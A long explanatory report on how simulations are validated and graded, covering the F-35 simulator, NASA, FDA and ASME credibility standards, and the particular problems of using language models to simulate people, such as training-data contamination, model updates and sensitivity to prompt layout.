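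For conditions with no live data, testers can also use expert review or more detailed simulators. Under the manual, missing live data may still prevent accreditation. "May" leaves room for judgement, but an official who wants to refuse accreditation can cite a written rule, which Columbia's engineers did not have.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the more important programs, reviews their validation plans and independently analyzes the results. In these programs, the simulation must be accredited before the runs that count towards the evaluation begin, unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

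### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 stealth fighter is DoD's most expensive weapon program. Before approving full-rate production, DoD needed to know how the aircraft would perform against large numbers of modern enemy weapons. DoD's outdoor test ranges could not provide these conditions, so the test plan included 64 simulator trials. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, these made up 42% of the required mission trials.

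Lockheed Martin, the F-35's manufacturer, was supposed to build the simulator. *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the work fell far behind schedule despite $250 million of spending. A government team took over the job with a new simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), which runs the F-35's own mission software alongside models of other weapons and threats.

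In 2019, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation thought the Joint Simulation Environment's (JSE) models of the aircraft and its enemies were likely to meet the requirements. But in August 2020 the program office concluded that the JSE did not fully represent the F-35 and that testers could not use it until it was fixed, according to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2021). Defense Daily reported that the program office then asked three universities whether the JSE was feasible at all.

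The schedule kept slipping until late 2022, when the operational testers proposed what AFOTEC, the Air Force's test centre, calls a "non-traditional VV&A approach". The testers joined the validation team and took over management of the JSE program. This sped up the accreditation, but it also made the people who needed the simulator responsible for getting it ready, so outside review became more important.

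The F-35's executive committee accredited the Joint Simulation Environment "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that 65 deficiencies remained, some of them in the models of the aircraft, the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds for these deficiencies and judged that the tests would still be adequate. The testers finished all 64 trials by 21 September. DOT&E's report on the results is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much the deficiencies mattered.

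DoD approved full-rate production in March 2024. The program had once expected approval by the end of 2019, according to Breaking Defense (2023), and that was already years behind the original plan. GAO blamed the delay largely on the simulator. DoD bought aircraft in the meantime. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) notes that more than 900 of them, over a third of the planned total, had been delivered before the approval, and that the factory had been working at or near full rate for several years. The trials came too late to inform any of those purchases, though they could still help pilots and commanders decide how to use the aircraft. Anyone who wants a simulation to inform a decision has to validate it before the decision is effectively made.

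The accreditation also soon went out of date, because the next round of simulated trials needs a model of the aircraft with newer software. Engineers began installing that model in August 2024, and DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* lists its formal accreditation as planned for early fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. After that, the program plans to fund only two more updates of the model, although DOT&E wants one for every release of new capabilities.

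In missile defence, the problem is instead that the simulation is unfinished. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* reports that the Missile Defense Agency stopped funding a detailed simulation of the whole system in fiscal year 2024, and that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. Independent accreditation of the existing models has sped up, but the Patriot system still has no accredited model, and enemy missiles are developing faster than the models of them. The US military uses these defences anyway, so refusing to accredit a simulation keeps a bad forecast out of the evaluation but doesn't stop the weapon from being used.

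### Is VV&A too slow?

People often complain that VV&A is slow and turns into paperwork. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing* makes a broader complaint about slowness.

*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a news report, covers a GAO audit that found problems with all kinds of testing are one reason DoD has not developed weapons quickly. GAO wants testers to have a say earlier, while a program is still planning how to buy the weapon.

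The JSE case only partly supports this complaint. VV&A took a long time, but GAO attributes the years of delay to trouble developing the simulator. Faster paperwork in 2020 would have meant accrediting a simulator that did not represent the aircraft.

The worry about paperwork is better founded, because Instruction 5000.61 sets a minimum for what teams must record but not for accuracy. In Hall and Turner's criteria for the missile trainer, nearly every measure consists of experts reviewing something and accepting it. A team could fill in all four templates with little more than these expert reviews. The manual's rules on live data and statistics make this harder, but they apply only to simulations that replace required weapons tests. A simulation that helps a headquarters choose between war plans falls under the looser instruction.

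Defenders of VV&A reply that the effort should depend on the risk, which is also official DoD policy. Hall and Turner say a team needs much more evidence when a simulator error could kill someone than when trainees would soon notice and correct it. This is a good answer to the charge of waste, but somebody has to rate the risk, and a team that is short of money has a reason to rate it low.

For major weapons, DOT&E is supposed to provide an independent check, but it now has far fewer staff to do so. The Secretary of Defense ordered cuts to the office in May 2025. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 over roughly the same period. Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programs to oversee, or programs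 in areas where they lacked expertise.

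## How do engineers and regulators grade a simulation's credibility?

Military accreditation ends in a decision about whether to use a simulator. NASA, medical-device regulators and a US nuclear weapons laboratory have developed ways to grade the evidence behind a simulation, so that decision-makers can see how strong that evidence is. A simulation with a good grade can still have large errors, and engineers disagree about how useful the grades are.

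### NASA's eleven grades

The current version of NASA's post-Columbia standard, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024 and has two separate assessments.

The first assessment covers the simulator itself, and its developers complete it before they release the simulator. It has five factors:

- the origin and quality of the data used to build the simulator
- verification
- validation
- technical reviews of the development
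- management of the development

The second covers a particular set of results, and has six:

- how closely this use matches the simulator's permitted and previous uses
- the origin and quality of the input data
- how well the analysts have described the uncertainty
- how well they know which inputs the results are most sensitive to
- technical reviews of the analysis
- management of the analysis

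Each factor gets a grade from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A team has to meet every condition for a grade to receive it. NASA warns against combining the grades into one score. An average would let excellent record-keeping make up for never having compared the simulator with reality.

The table gives the grades for validation, with examples for the town traffic simulator from earlier.

| Grade | What NASA requires | Example: the traffic simulator |
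|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Nobody has checked the design |
| 1 | A clear intended use, and a sound concept that addresses it | Engineers can justify the design but have not compared its output with real traffic |
| 2 | Agreement with measurements from a representative system, on at least some important outputs, at points within the real system's operating range | Delays match those on a similar road in another town |
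| 3 | Agreement with measurements from the real system in a representative environment, on all important outputs, across a significant part of the operating range | Delays and queues match sensor data from the main road on most kinds of day |
| 4 | Agreement with measurements from the real system in its operating environment, on all outputs, across the whole operating range | Every output matches the main road on every kind of day, including holidays |

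For grades 2 to 4, a team can instead compare its simulator with a more detailed one that already has the same grade.

A simulator must meet the conditions for a 1 before it can get a 2 or higher, however well it fits the data. The generated loan program that ignored how long applicants took would not meet those conditions, even though it reproduced every recorded outcome.

The team decides in advance what counts as agreement. NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty range around the simulator's average overlaps the range around the measured average. This test is weak on its own because poor measurements have wide ranges, which overlap more easily.

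Having two assessments helps when someone wants to use an old simulator for a new purpose. If the town uses its traffic simulator to plan the holiday parade, the simulator keeps its validation grade, but the results get a low grade for use. A 4 for use requires conditions inside the domain of validation and a purpose nearly identical to previous ones. The parade would get a 2 at best, which is the grade for a use that differs moderately from earlier ones but stays within the limits where the simulator functions.

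An error that nobody has thought of doesn't lower a simulation's uncertainty grade. A grade of 1 requires analysts to identify sources of uncertainty in the inputs and describe them in words. For a 3, they calculate how all the known sources affect most of the outputs, and for a 4 they do a full statistical analysis of every output.

### A warning label, but no minimum grade

NASA allows teams to use a simulator outside its domain of validation, but they must put a warning, called a placard, on the simulator and its results. In it, they must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this might affect the results. For Columbia, the team would have had to warn that the foam was hundreds of times larger than any test piece.

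"By how much" is easy to answer for a piece of foam but harder for a parade. The town's engineers could compare the expected number of cars with the busiest weekday in their data, but that comparison would not measure how differently visitors drive.

Reports to decision-makers must also warn of known defects, broken assumptions and any acceptance criteria the simulator failed to meet, and estimate, at least roughly, how much each one matters. They must give the uncertainty in the results as a number or a description, or state clearly that no estimate exists. NASA recommends, but doesn't require, including dissenting technical opinions.

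The standard sets no minimum grade and requires teams only to work out their grades and report them. Each project sets its own thresholds, records them with its other acceptance criteria, and reports any gap between the thresholds and the grades it achieved. A separate technical authority within NASA is responsible for ensuring the outcome is appropriate.

Letting each project set its own threshold is reasonable, because a single minimum for all of NASA would be too strict for some decisions and too lenient for others. But a project that is short of time can set a low threshold and then meet it. A simulator can also comply with the reporting rules even if no one has ever compared it with measurements, as long as the report discloses this.

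Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design US nuclear weapons, has a similar scheme. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, set out its original form. According to Mobility Engineering's *Model Maturity Assessment and Certification*, it grades six elements on a four-point scale:

- how faithfully the simulator represents the object and its geometry
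- how faithfully it represents the physics and materials
- whether the code is correct
- whether the numerical solutions are accurate
- validation
- uncertainty and sensitivity analysis

Experts assign the grades using their judgement. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call a later version of the maturity model an "expert elicitation tool" and say that Sandia National Laboratories has used it mainly for physics-based simulations of nuclear weapons. Sandia says explicitly that the grades describe the maturity of the modelling effort, not whether the predictions are accurate enough for the application.

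### Matching the evidence to the risk

V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for medical devices, gives more help with deciding how much evidence is enough. Its principle is that a model's credibility should match how heavily a decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be (ASME, 2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its guidance for device manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, explained the guidance in a webinar of the same name. The guidance has nine steps, and the first three determine how demanding the others are.

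A manufacturer first states the question of interest, which should be specific and about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan's example of a good question is whether an implant would resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads.

The manufacturer then describes the context of use, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be.

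The third step is to assess the model risk, which is the chance that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. This combines ratings of the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence and lower if there is other evidence, such as animal tests. Consequence ranges from inconvenience to serious injury or death, and the rating should take into account how likely the harm is. NASA rates influence and consequence in much the same way to decide which simulations its standard must cover.

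The manufacturer then plans its evidence. For each aspect, it defines a scale, such as testing one sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis, and picks a level that suits the risk. FDA recommends that manufacturers show it the plan before carrying it out. After the tests, the manufacturer has to argue that the evidence it obtained is adequate, which depends partly on how close the predictions come to a safety threshold. A 5% error matters a great deal if the margin is 4%, but very little if an implant is predicted to withstand three times the expected load.

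Like NASA, the FDA doesn't set a required level of credibility. Manufacturers have to work that out with the agency case by case. The FDA's guidance covers only models based on physics or other first principles, so it excludes standalone machine-learning models.

### A worked example: plates for broken ribs

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a simulation of a titanium plate that surgeons use to hold a broken rib together. The simulation imitates a standard bench test in which rollers press on the plate until it bends. The paper considers two uses of this simulation.

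In the first, the manufacturer of an 8-hole plate wants to know whether versions with 10 or 12 holes would perform worse. The simulation is the only evidence, so its influence is high. A plate that fails could injure the patient or lead to another operation, which Park and Lee rated as a medium consequence.

In the second case, the manufacturer wants to add plates that are already curved to fit the rib. It tests these on the bench as well as simulating them, so the simulation's influence falls to medium. The consequence of an error is the same.

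The lower risk allows a larger error. When the simulation is the only evidence, it has to match the bench tests to within 5%, with uncertainty taken into account. When it only supplements bench tests, 10% is enough. Errors for the curved plates reached about 7%, so the simulator passed the 10% limit but would have failed the 5% one. The looser limit makes sense because the manufacturer has bent real curved plates and doesn't rely on the simulation to find a weak one.

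For the first use, Park and Lee compared the simulator with bench tests of the flat 8-hole plate. The five outputs differed from the measurements by 2.2% to 4.7%, all within the limit. They then simulated the longer plates and found that the extra holes changed every output by less than 0.2%. This is plausible, because the bench test keeps the rollers the same distance apart however long the plate is. But no one bent a real 10-hole or 12-hole plate. The first use relies on the simulation as stand-alone evidence, and Park and Lee accept that such tests would be necessary before it could serve in that role.

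The study also shows how much room the framework leaves for judgement. Park and Lee had usable results from only four flat plates, all tested under one condition, so they set lower goals for those two factors. They should have derived the goals from the risk, as V&V 40 prescribes.

They also tried six values for the friction between the plate and the rollers, and chose the one they judged closest to the bench results. They then used the same bench results to validate the simulator. The US military's rule against validating a simulator with data used to fit it would forbid this. Friction hardly affects the plate's simulated stiffness, so the agreement on stiffness is still some evidence that the simulator is accurate. But across the six values, the simulated force needed to bend the plate by 10 mm went from 9% too low to 12% too high, so the agreement on force is partly a result of which friction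 value they chose.

### How far is the simulation from the truth?

A percentage difference ignores the fact that the measurement is uncertain too. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, has a method for dealing with this. It starts with the comparison error:

E = S − D

Here S is the simulated value and D is the measured one, the data. As *Verification and Validation* (2021) sets out for simulations of turbulence, E is a mixture of four errors. The one that validation is trying to find is the model error, which comes from the simulator representing the world wrongly. The other three come from inexact inputs, from numerical approximations in the computer's calculations, and from the measurement. If those three are independent of each other, their combined uncertainty is:

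u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_data²)

Here u_num, u_input and u_data are the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties, each expressed as a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% probability that the model error lies between E − 2u and E + 2u.

Park and Lee's results include a case where E is well outside u. Bending the plate by 10 mm took 143.28 newtons on the bench and 136.49 in the simulation, so E is −6.79. The input uncertainty was 0.88 and the measurement uncertainty 1.51. They had not quantified the numerical uncertainty and set it to zero. This gives:

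u = √(0² + 0.88² + 1.51²) = 1.75

E is nearly four times as large as u, so the simulator has a real fault. The model error is probably between −10.3 and −3.3 newtons, which means the simulated force is 2% to 7% too low. Park and Lee attribute this to their simplified description of how titanium behaves once it has bent permanently. The simulator would still be good enough for a decision that could tolerate an error of 10%.

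For a case where E is well inside u, take the plate's stiffness and imagine that the laboratory had poor instruments. The simulated stiffness was 58.90 newtons per millimetre and the measured stiffness 57.65, so E is about 1.3. Park and Lee's input uncertainty was 1.04. Suppose that the measurement uncertainty had been 5:

u = √(0² + 1.04² + 5²) = 5.1

E is now only a quarter of u. The engineers have found no fault, but the model error could be anywhere from about −9 to +11.5, so the simulator might be perfect or might make the plate 20% too stiff. They can conclude only that any fault is too small for this test to detect. They need better measurements before they can say the simulator is accurate.

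The real laboratory measured stiffness much more precisely, with an uncertainty of 0.19. That makes u 1.06 and puts the model error between about −0.9 and +3.4. This range is far more informative, even though E is now slightly larger than u. Treating a small ratio of E to u as passing therefore rewards imprecise measurements.

It makes more sense to compare the whole range with the error that the decision can tolerate. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) similarly defines validation as assessing whether the real quantity is within some tolerance of the prediction, with the intended use determining the tolerance. For the rib plate simulator, the observed difference in stiffness is 2.2%, but the top of the range is 5.9% of the measured value, so the evidence does not quite establish that the error is below the 5% limit.

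The answer also depends on how well the engineers estimate u. In Park and Lee's set-up, a plate's bending strength is eight times the force at which it starts to bend permanently, so the simulator's percentage error is the same for both, 2.84%. But the force passed their statistical test and the strength failed it, because the absolute error was eight times larger for the strength while their estimate of the measurement uncertainty was only three times larger.

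Even a careful V&V 20 comparison measures the simulator's error only under the conditions tested, so the figures for the 8-hole plate do not give the error for a 12-hole plate.

### Process or reliability?

In ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation*, engineer Barna Szabó argues that the ASME and NASA standards establish credibility, when decision-makers need reliability. He uses "credibility" to mean evidence that a team carried out the right activities, and "reliability" to mean that the particular numbers decision-makers will use are accurate enough. A team could comply fully with the standards and still not know how large its errors are.

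In one of his examples, a spacecraft's managers need every margin of safety to be correct to within 3%, but they could not tell from a chart of NASA grades whether the margins are that accurate. In another, an officer in a war zone must either destroy a damaged helicopter or have someone fly it 250 miles for repairs, and needs to know the probability that it will fail catastrophically on the way.

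Szabó wants organisations to make software suppliers show that they meet technical criteria for reliability. He has a commercial interest in this because his firm, Engineering Software Research and Development (ESRD), sells simulation software. He says that older programs of the same type were not designed with reliability in mind. He also says, without giving figures, that the large majority of past and present model development projects are "improper", for example because they cannot control their numerical errors. These points don't make his main argument wrong, and anyone can check it against the standards.

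Credibility grades don't directly measure how accurate a simulation's predictions are. Four of NASA's eleven factors cover reviews and management, which can be excellent even when the predictions are poor. A score of 3 for validation doesn't establish whether the typical error is 2% or 20%, because that depends on what the project team decided to count as agreement. NASA also accepts a statement that no uncertainty estimate exists. Sandia says it makes no judgement about whether predictions are accurate enough. The rib plate study shows that a team can adjust its goals to suit its evidence.

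The standards also cover how accurate a simulation is, so Szabó is wrong to treat them as if they were all about process. Engineers who follow V&V 20, one of the standards he criticizes, get what he asks for, a numerical range for the error in a specific quantity. NASA requires projects to write down criteria for validation and uncertainty, and to warn decision-makers about any they don't meet. On NASA's scale, a simulator can't score above 1 for validation unless its results agree with measurements or with a better simulator. FDA asks manufacturers to consider how their predictions compare with safety thresholds. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, teaches engineers to judge a model's predictive capability separately from its adequacy for the intended use.

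So compliance with NASA's standard is good evidence that a team has disclosed what it knows, but weak evidence that its predictions are accurate. A manager who hears that a simulation "meets 7009B" should ask for the grades, the error range for the quantity that matters, and the largest error acceptable for the decision. The managers of Szabó's spacecraft could then compare that range with their 3%.

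The helicopter is a harder case because probably nobody has tested one with that particular damage. Szabó says that predictions are reliable only within the range of conditions for which engineers have data to calibrate the model, so a precise probability of failure would rest on extrapolation. A low grade and a warning label would be more useful to the officer than a number that looks reliable but isn't.

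## Do these standards work for language models?

NASA and the FDA have begun to explain how their rules apply to AI. Most of their advice concerns models that engineers train themselves on data they collected for the purpose. People who run a language-model simulator usually didn't build the language model and don't know what data it was trained on.

### What the standards bodies say

According to the handbook that accompanies NASA's standard (NASA, 2026), whether the standard applies depends on what the AI does. If the AI is the simulator, or plays a significant part in producing the results, the standard should apply in most cases. If the AI only supports the work, as a chatbot or note-taking program does, the standard may be less relevant, and NASA recommends other criteria.

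By this test, the standard covers a language model that predicts how citizens will react to a wage subsidy. But NASA also says, in a warning about commercial tools, that generative AI tools are outside the handbook's scope. NASA probably meant chatbots that help engineers with paperwork, but a team that wanted to avoid the standard could quote that sentence.

The FDA's device guidance leaves out standalone machine-learning models, but its separate draft guidance for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models whose output helps to show whether a drug is safe, effective and properly made. The draft has seven steps, and the first three are much the same as for devices. The company defines the question, defines the context of use and rates the risk. In the fourth step, it plans how to establish that the model's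 output is credible. In the last three, it carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures, and decides whether the model is adequate for this use.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials was observed in hospital for 24 hours. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The decision would depend on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, an AI model checks how full the vials of a drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong volume would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium.

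The first three steps suit a language-model simulator well. For example, Echo, the Singapore government's app, has little influence if officials also consult a real focus group, and much more if they get used to skipping the focus group. Problems begin at the fourth step, where FDA asks for information about the model that its users may be unable to get.

Drug Discovery News listed the draft in 2026 as "still pending finalization". According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the agency's drug centre drew on its experience with over 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023 for the draft. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA and the European Medicines Agency also issued ten guiding principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. These are general and do not replace the seven steps.

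ASME's machine learning subcommittee, VVUQ 70, covers models of mechanical systems and industrial processes, so its work will probably be of limited help with simulated people.

### Design, code and data

The existing standards rest on several assumptions about simulators. The table shows how well those assumptions hold when a language model plays people or decides outcomes, and when the model only writes code that then runs without it.

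| Assumption | Language model plays people or decides outcomes | Language model wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has set out how the simulator is supposed to work | Fails for the people, holds for their surroundings | Holds if someone reads the code |
| Engineers can check the code against a specification | Bends: they can check only some of the behaviour | Holds |
| The origins of the data are known | Fails for most models | Holds for the organisation's own records |
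| The validation data were absent from training | Fails for well-known events | Usually holds for private records |
| The version stays the same | Bends: holds if the user keeps a copy of the model | Holds |
| Small changes to the inputs have small effects | Fails for some models and some inputs | Depends on the program, but engineers can test it |

NASA wants developers to write down a simulator's design and check that it makes sense before they build it. For a traffic simulator, the design would include a rule for how drivers choose their route. In a simulator built on a language model, a prompt can describe a small-business owner, but it doesn't set out how that owner weighs the cost of higher wages against a subsidy, and nobody designed that part of the model. A strict assessor could therefore give this simulator a 0 for validation on NASA's scale, because even a 1 requires a sound design.

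The best reply is that many useful statistical models don't describe how the world works either. NASA accepts that engineers can often evaluate AI models much like other statistical models, by testing their predictions on independent data. This is reasonable for predictions in familiar conditions, but it requires independent data, which is unusually hard to get for language models.

Engineers can verify part of a language-model simulator in the normal way, for example by checking that the program awards the right number of points when simulated people play a game. They can also test the language model itself wherever there is a definite right answer, as in the tabletop role-playing study that checked whether persuasive wording changed a ruling. But most of what modellers want from a simulated person has no right answer in a specification. If a persona described as cautious takes a gamble,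 that might be a fault or what a cautious person would do.

The origins of the training data are a bigger problem. Many developers of "open" models release only the weights, the numbers that training produces. Users can inspect and modify such a model, but they can't see the data it was trained on. NASA warns that this "may make evaluating the AI model difficult or impossible". Where applicable, it wants evidence that there were enough training data to fit every parameter, and that the data covered abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. It also wants developers to look for coincidental patterns in the data, and for data so clean that the model can't handle messy inputs. FDA wants companies that start from a pre-trained model to specify the dataset used to train it.

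Users of a commercial language model can supply almost none of this. GovTech, which built Echo, knows where its focus-group transcripts came from, but the transcripts are a tiny addition to the data the model had already been trained on.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test data, or accounts of it, in a model's training data. Suppose a finance ministry tests its simulated citizens by describing a 2015 tax rise to them and comparing their reactions with what really happened. The language model's training data probably includes news reports of the protests, economists' studies of the tax, and perhaps the finance minister's memoirs.

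If the simulated citizens protest, the model may be good at representing how people respond to taxes, or its training data may have included reports that the real citizens protested. Both explanations predict the same result, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Only the first would help the ministry with next year's tax, because nobody has written about its effects yet.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading the score can be. Suppose the ministry asks a series of yes-or-no questions about past policies, and the simulator answers correctly whenever the model remembers the outcome. Its score is then:

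A = r + (1 − r) × s

Here A is the share of questions the model gets right, r is the share it remembers, and s is its accuracy on the rest. A model that remembers nothing and predicts with 90% accuracy would score 90%, but so would one that remembers 80% of the outcomes and gets half of the others right by chance, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The ministry knows A but can't measure r directly.

The US military has a rule against validating a simulator with the data used to build it. Following that rule requires knowing which data those were, and a language model's user may not be able to find out. FDA suggests that a company could get independent test data from a different clinical trial or health care system. This works for a model trained only on the company's own patients, but a language model's training data may include text about both trials.

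Contamination can also affect how simulated people behave before the outcome. Nearly everything written about the diplomacy of July 1914 is by people who knew war followed. A simulated diplomat may therefore be more alarmed than the real ones were, and telling the model to forget the war doesn't remove the war from its training data.

Contamination does not always make a simulator look better than it is. If the model has learned a famous experimental result that later researchers failed to reproduce, the simulated people may reproduce the textbook result instead of responding as real people do.

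Governments consult human experts who have read history, and a language model that has read a great deal about taxes may well be better at predicting the effects of the next one. But testing the model on past taxes doesn't show this, because it may already have read the results, just as a political forecaster already knows who won the last election.

One remedy is to test the simulator on events that happened after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. The model then has no access to the outcomes, as long as the tester turns off web search and the developer hasn't trained the model on newer text since.

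The main drawback is that there are few such events. Someone tossing a coin would correctly predict the direction of at least eight out of ten more than 5% of the time, so a simulator that gets eight right has provided only weak evidence that it works. Most of the events will also come from a fairly ordinary year or two, so they provide little evidence about how the simulator would perform in a severe crisis. For many policies, nobody will have measured what would have happened without them. And when a new version of the model has a later cutoff, its training data may cover all ten events, and the tester has to start again.

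Unpublished studies avoid some of these problems. A ministry or company may have old experiments that it never released, and these can measure the effect of an intervention directly. The tester needs to check that no press release or conference talk revealed the results. If the study closely resembles published ones, a correct prediction shows only that the simulator can apply a known finding to a very similar case, which is still useful if the decision also involves a very similar case.

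Testing can also expose unpublished data to a model. NASA warns that many commercial tools learn from what their users type in, which makes them unsuitable for data that isn't already public. If a tester pastes the results of a private experiment into such a tool, the next version of the model may learn them, and they would no longer be a fair test of it.

Testers can also alter a famous case so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, they might change the payoffs in a well-known economic game so that a different move becomes the best one. If the simulated players keep making the old move, they may be repeating the model's training data. This is a good way to detect memorization but a poor way to validate a simulator, because testers would have to run a new experiment to learn how real people play the altered game.

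Changing only the names of people and countries is easier but is a weaker test, since the model may still recognise the story. The results are also hard to interpret, because a simulator that does worse after such a change may have been relying on memory or may just be sensitive to wording.

The cleanest solution is to predict the result of a test before carrying it out, as weapons testers do. An organisation that is about to run a real experiment can record the simulator's prediction first, with very little extra work. This doesn't help when an experiment is impossible, as it is for most wars.

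Contamination is a much smaller problem for generated code that simulates a loan office or a factory. The organisation's records have probably never been on the internet, so the engineers can set some aside before the language model writes the program.

### Changing versions

NASA expects developers to release a simulator as a fixed version and to evaluate, justify and authorise any change before releasing another. But the company that runs a commercial language model controls its version, and may update or retire it. A simulator that a ministry validated in March could be running on a different model by June, even if the ministry changed nothing.

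The ministry can avoid this by downloading a model with open weights and keeping a copy, but the copy will become outdated. The FDA warns of data drift, in which a model's performance changes when its inputs differ from its training data. A copy kept from 2026 would simulate the voters of 2028 with no data on what had happened to them in between.

Updating the model makes its knowledge more current, but the old validation evidence then comes from a different simulator. The F-35 simulator had a similar problem when the aircraft's software changed. FDA's approach is to monitor performance and repeat parts of the assessment after a change, with more effort where the risk is higher. For simulated people, this could mean keeping a fixed set of cases with known human results and rerunning them with each new model. A change in the scores would indicate a problem or at least need explaining, but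 even if the scores stay the same, the model may have changed in ways those cases don't cover.

### A bullet list instead of a paragraph

The idea of a domain of validation depends on small changes having small effects. Engineers who have tested a traffic simulator at 800 and 1,000 cars an hour will usually trust it at 900. But a language model's inputs include wording and layout, and no one can say which layouts lie between two tested ones.

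*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such details matter. Its first case study is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

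The researchers told each simulated player to be strategic and to maximise its own points. They wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, all with the same meaning, and ran each version 30 times. When two copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph.

The size of this effect depended heavily on the model. The gap was about 77 points for claude-haiku-4-5, 36 for gemini-2.5-flash and only 1 for deepseek-v3.2. A researcher who tested only deepseek-v3.2 would have concluded that the layout made no difference. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive, so users need to test the model they use.

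Some of these failures can be detected without any human data. The researchers also had gpt-5.2 play against a fixed opponent that always cooperates, which gives a player 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Players with the table earned 2.00 points per round more than players with the paragraph, the largest difference possible, so practically every time the former must have defected and the latter cooperated. Both had instructions to maximise their points, which only defecting does here, so an engineer could have caught the cooperation as a failure of verification.

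Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the players saw the history of previous rounds usually shifted it by less than 10 percentage points. The layout of the persona mattered much more than the layout of the history, which would have been hard to predict.

The second case study simulates a social network of 100 people with fixed opinions about regulating AI. They post, repost and reply for 15 rounds, and the researchers measure what share of these interactions is between people who agree. In the network where like-minded people were least likely to be connected at the start, the share was 46%. In two networks where they were slightly more likely to be connected, it was 54%. Showing people ten posts at a time instead of five raised the share from 54% to 57%.

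Ye and colleagues do not count the effect of the starting network as a fault. Real networks differ in this way too, and a good simulator should respond to the difference. Given this effect, a researcher could claim only that echo chambers form in some networks, not in all. But turning a paragraph into a bullet list corresponds to nothing in the real world, so a result that depends on it reflects the simulator's design.

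They propose auditing a simulator at three levels:

- **Agent:** which language model plays the people, and how the simulator represents their personas, beliefs and memories
- **Interaction:** who meets whom, what they can see and do, and how an intervention reaches them
- **System:** the network or institutions around them, and the size and make-up of the population

These levels contain eight kinds of design choice. A separate list has five kinds of change that should make no difference, such as layout, wording and the order of equivalent instructions. The audit should be stricter for stronger claims. Someone looking for hypotheses needs only to show that a result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model, while anyone recommending a policy needs the strictest audit.

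The obvious objection is that this testing takes too many runs. Suppose a team tries three options for each of the 13 kinds of change, with 30 runs of each version. Changing one thing at a time takes 27 versions and 810 runs, while trying every combination takes about 1.6 million versions. Ye and colleagues accept that nobody can test everything. They recommend starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim, trying several options for each, and reporting which choices nobody tested. This is sensible, although the prisoner's dilemma results suggest that researchers aren't very good at guessing which choices will affect a claim.

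Another objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Survey answers, for example, depend on how the questions are worded. Ye and colleagues agree but reply that other fields have developed routine ways to check for such sensitivity, while people who simulate societies with language models mostly haven't.

A robustness audit compares a simulator only with other versions of itself. The players run by deepseek-v3.2 cooperated about equally often whether they were given the paragraph or the bullet list, but this isn't evidence that real people would cooperate at that rate.

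## Do simulated people answer and act like real people?

To find out, several teams have run large-scale comparisons in which real and simulated people get the same questions, games or experiments. Their findings seem contradictory at first because a simulation can be accurate in different ways. It can correctly predict the average answer, particular people's answers, the differences between groups, or the effect of a change. A ministry that wants to know whether most voters like a wage subsidy needs only the average. If it wants to know how much a better leaflet would raise support, it needs the effect of a change, and a simulator that predicts averages well may be poor at predicting effects.

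### Copies of particular people

Some simulated respondents represent a type of person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio. Others, called digital twins, are supposed to answer as one real person, after the language model reads a lot of information about that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) collected such information from over 2,000 Americans, who each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences.

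People don't always give the same answer twice, so we shouldn't expect a twin to be perfect. When participants answered some of the questions again, their answers were about 82% consistent with their earlier ones. The twins were about 72% accurate on questions that the researchers had held back, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency.

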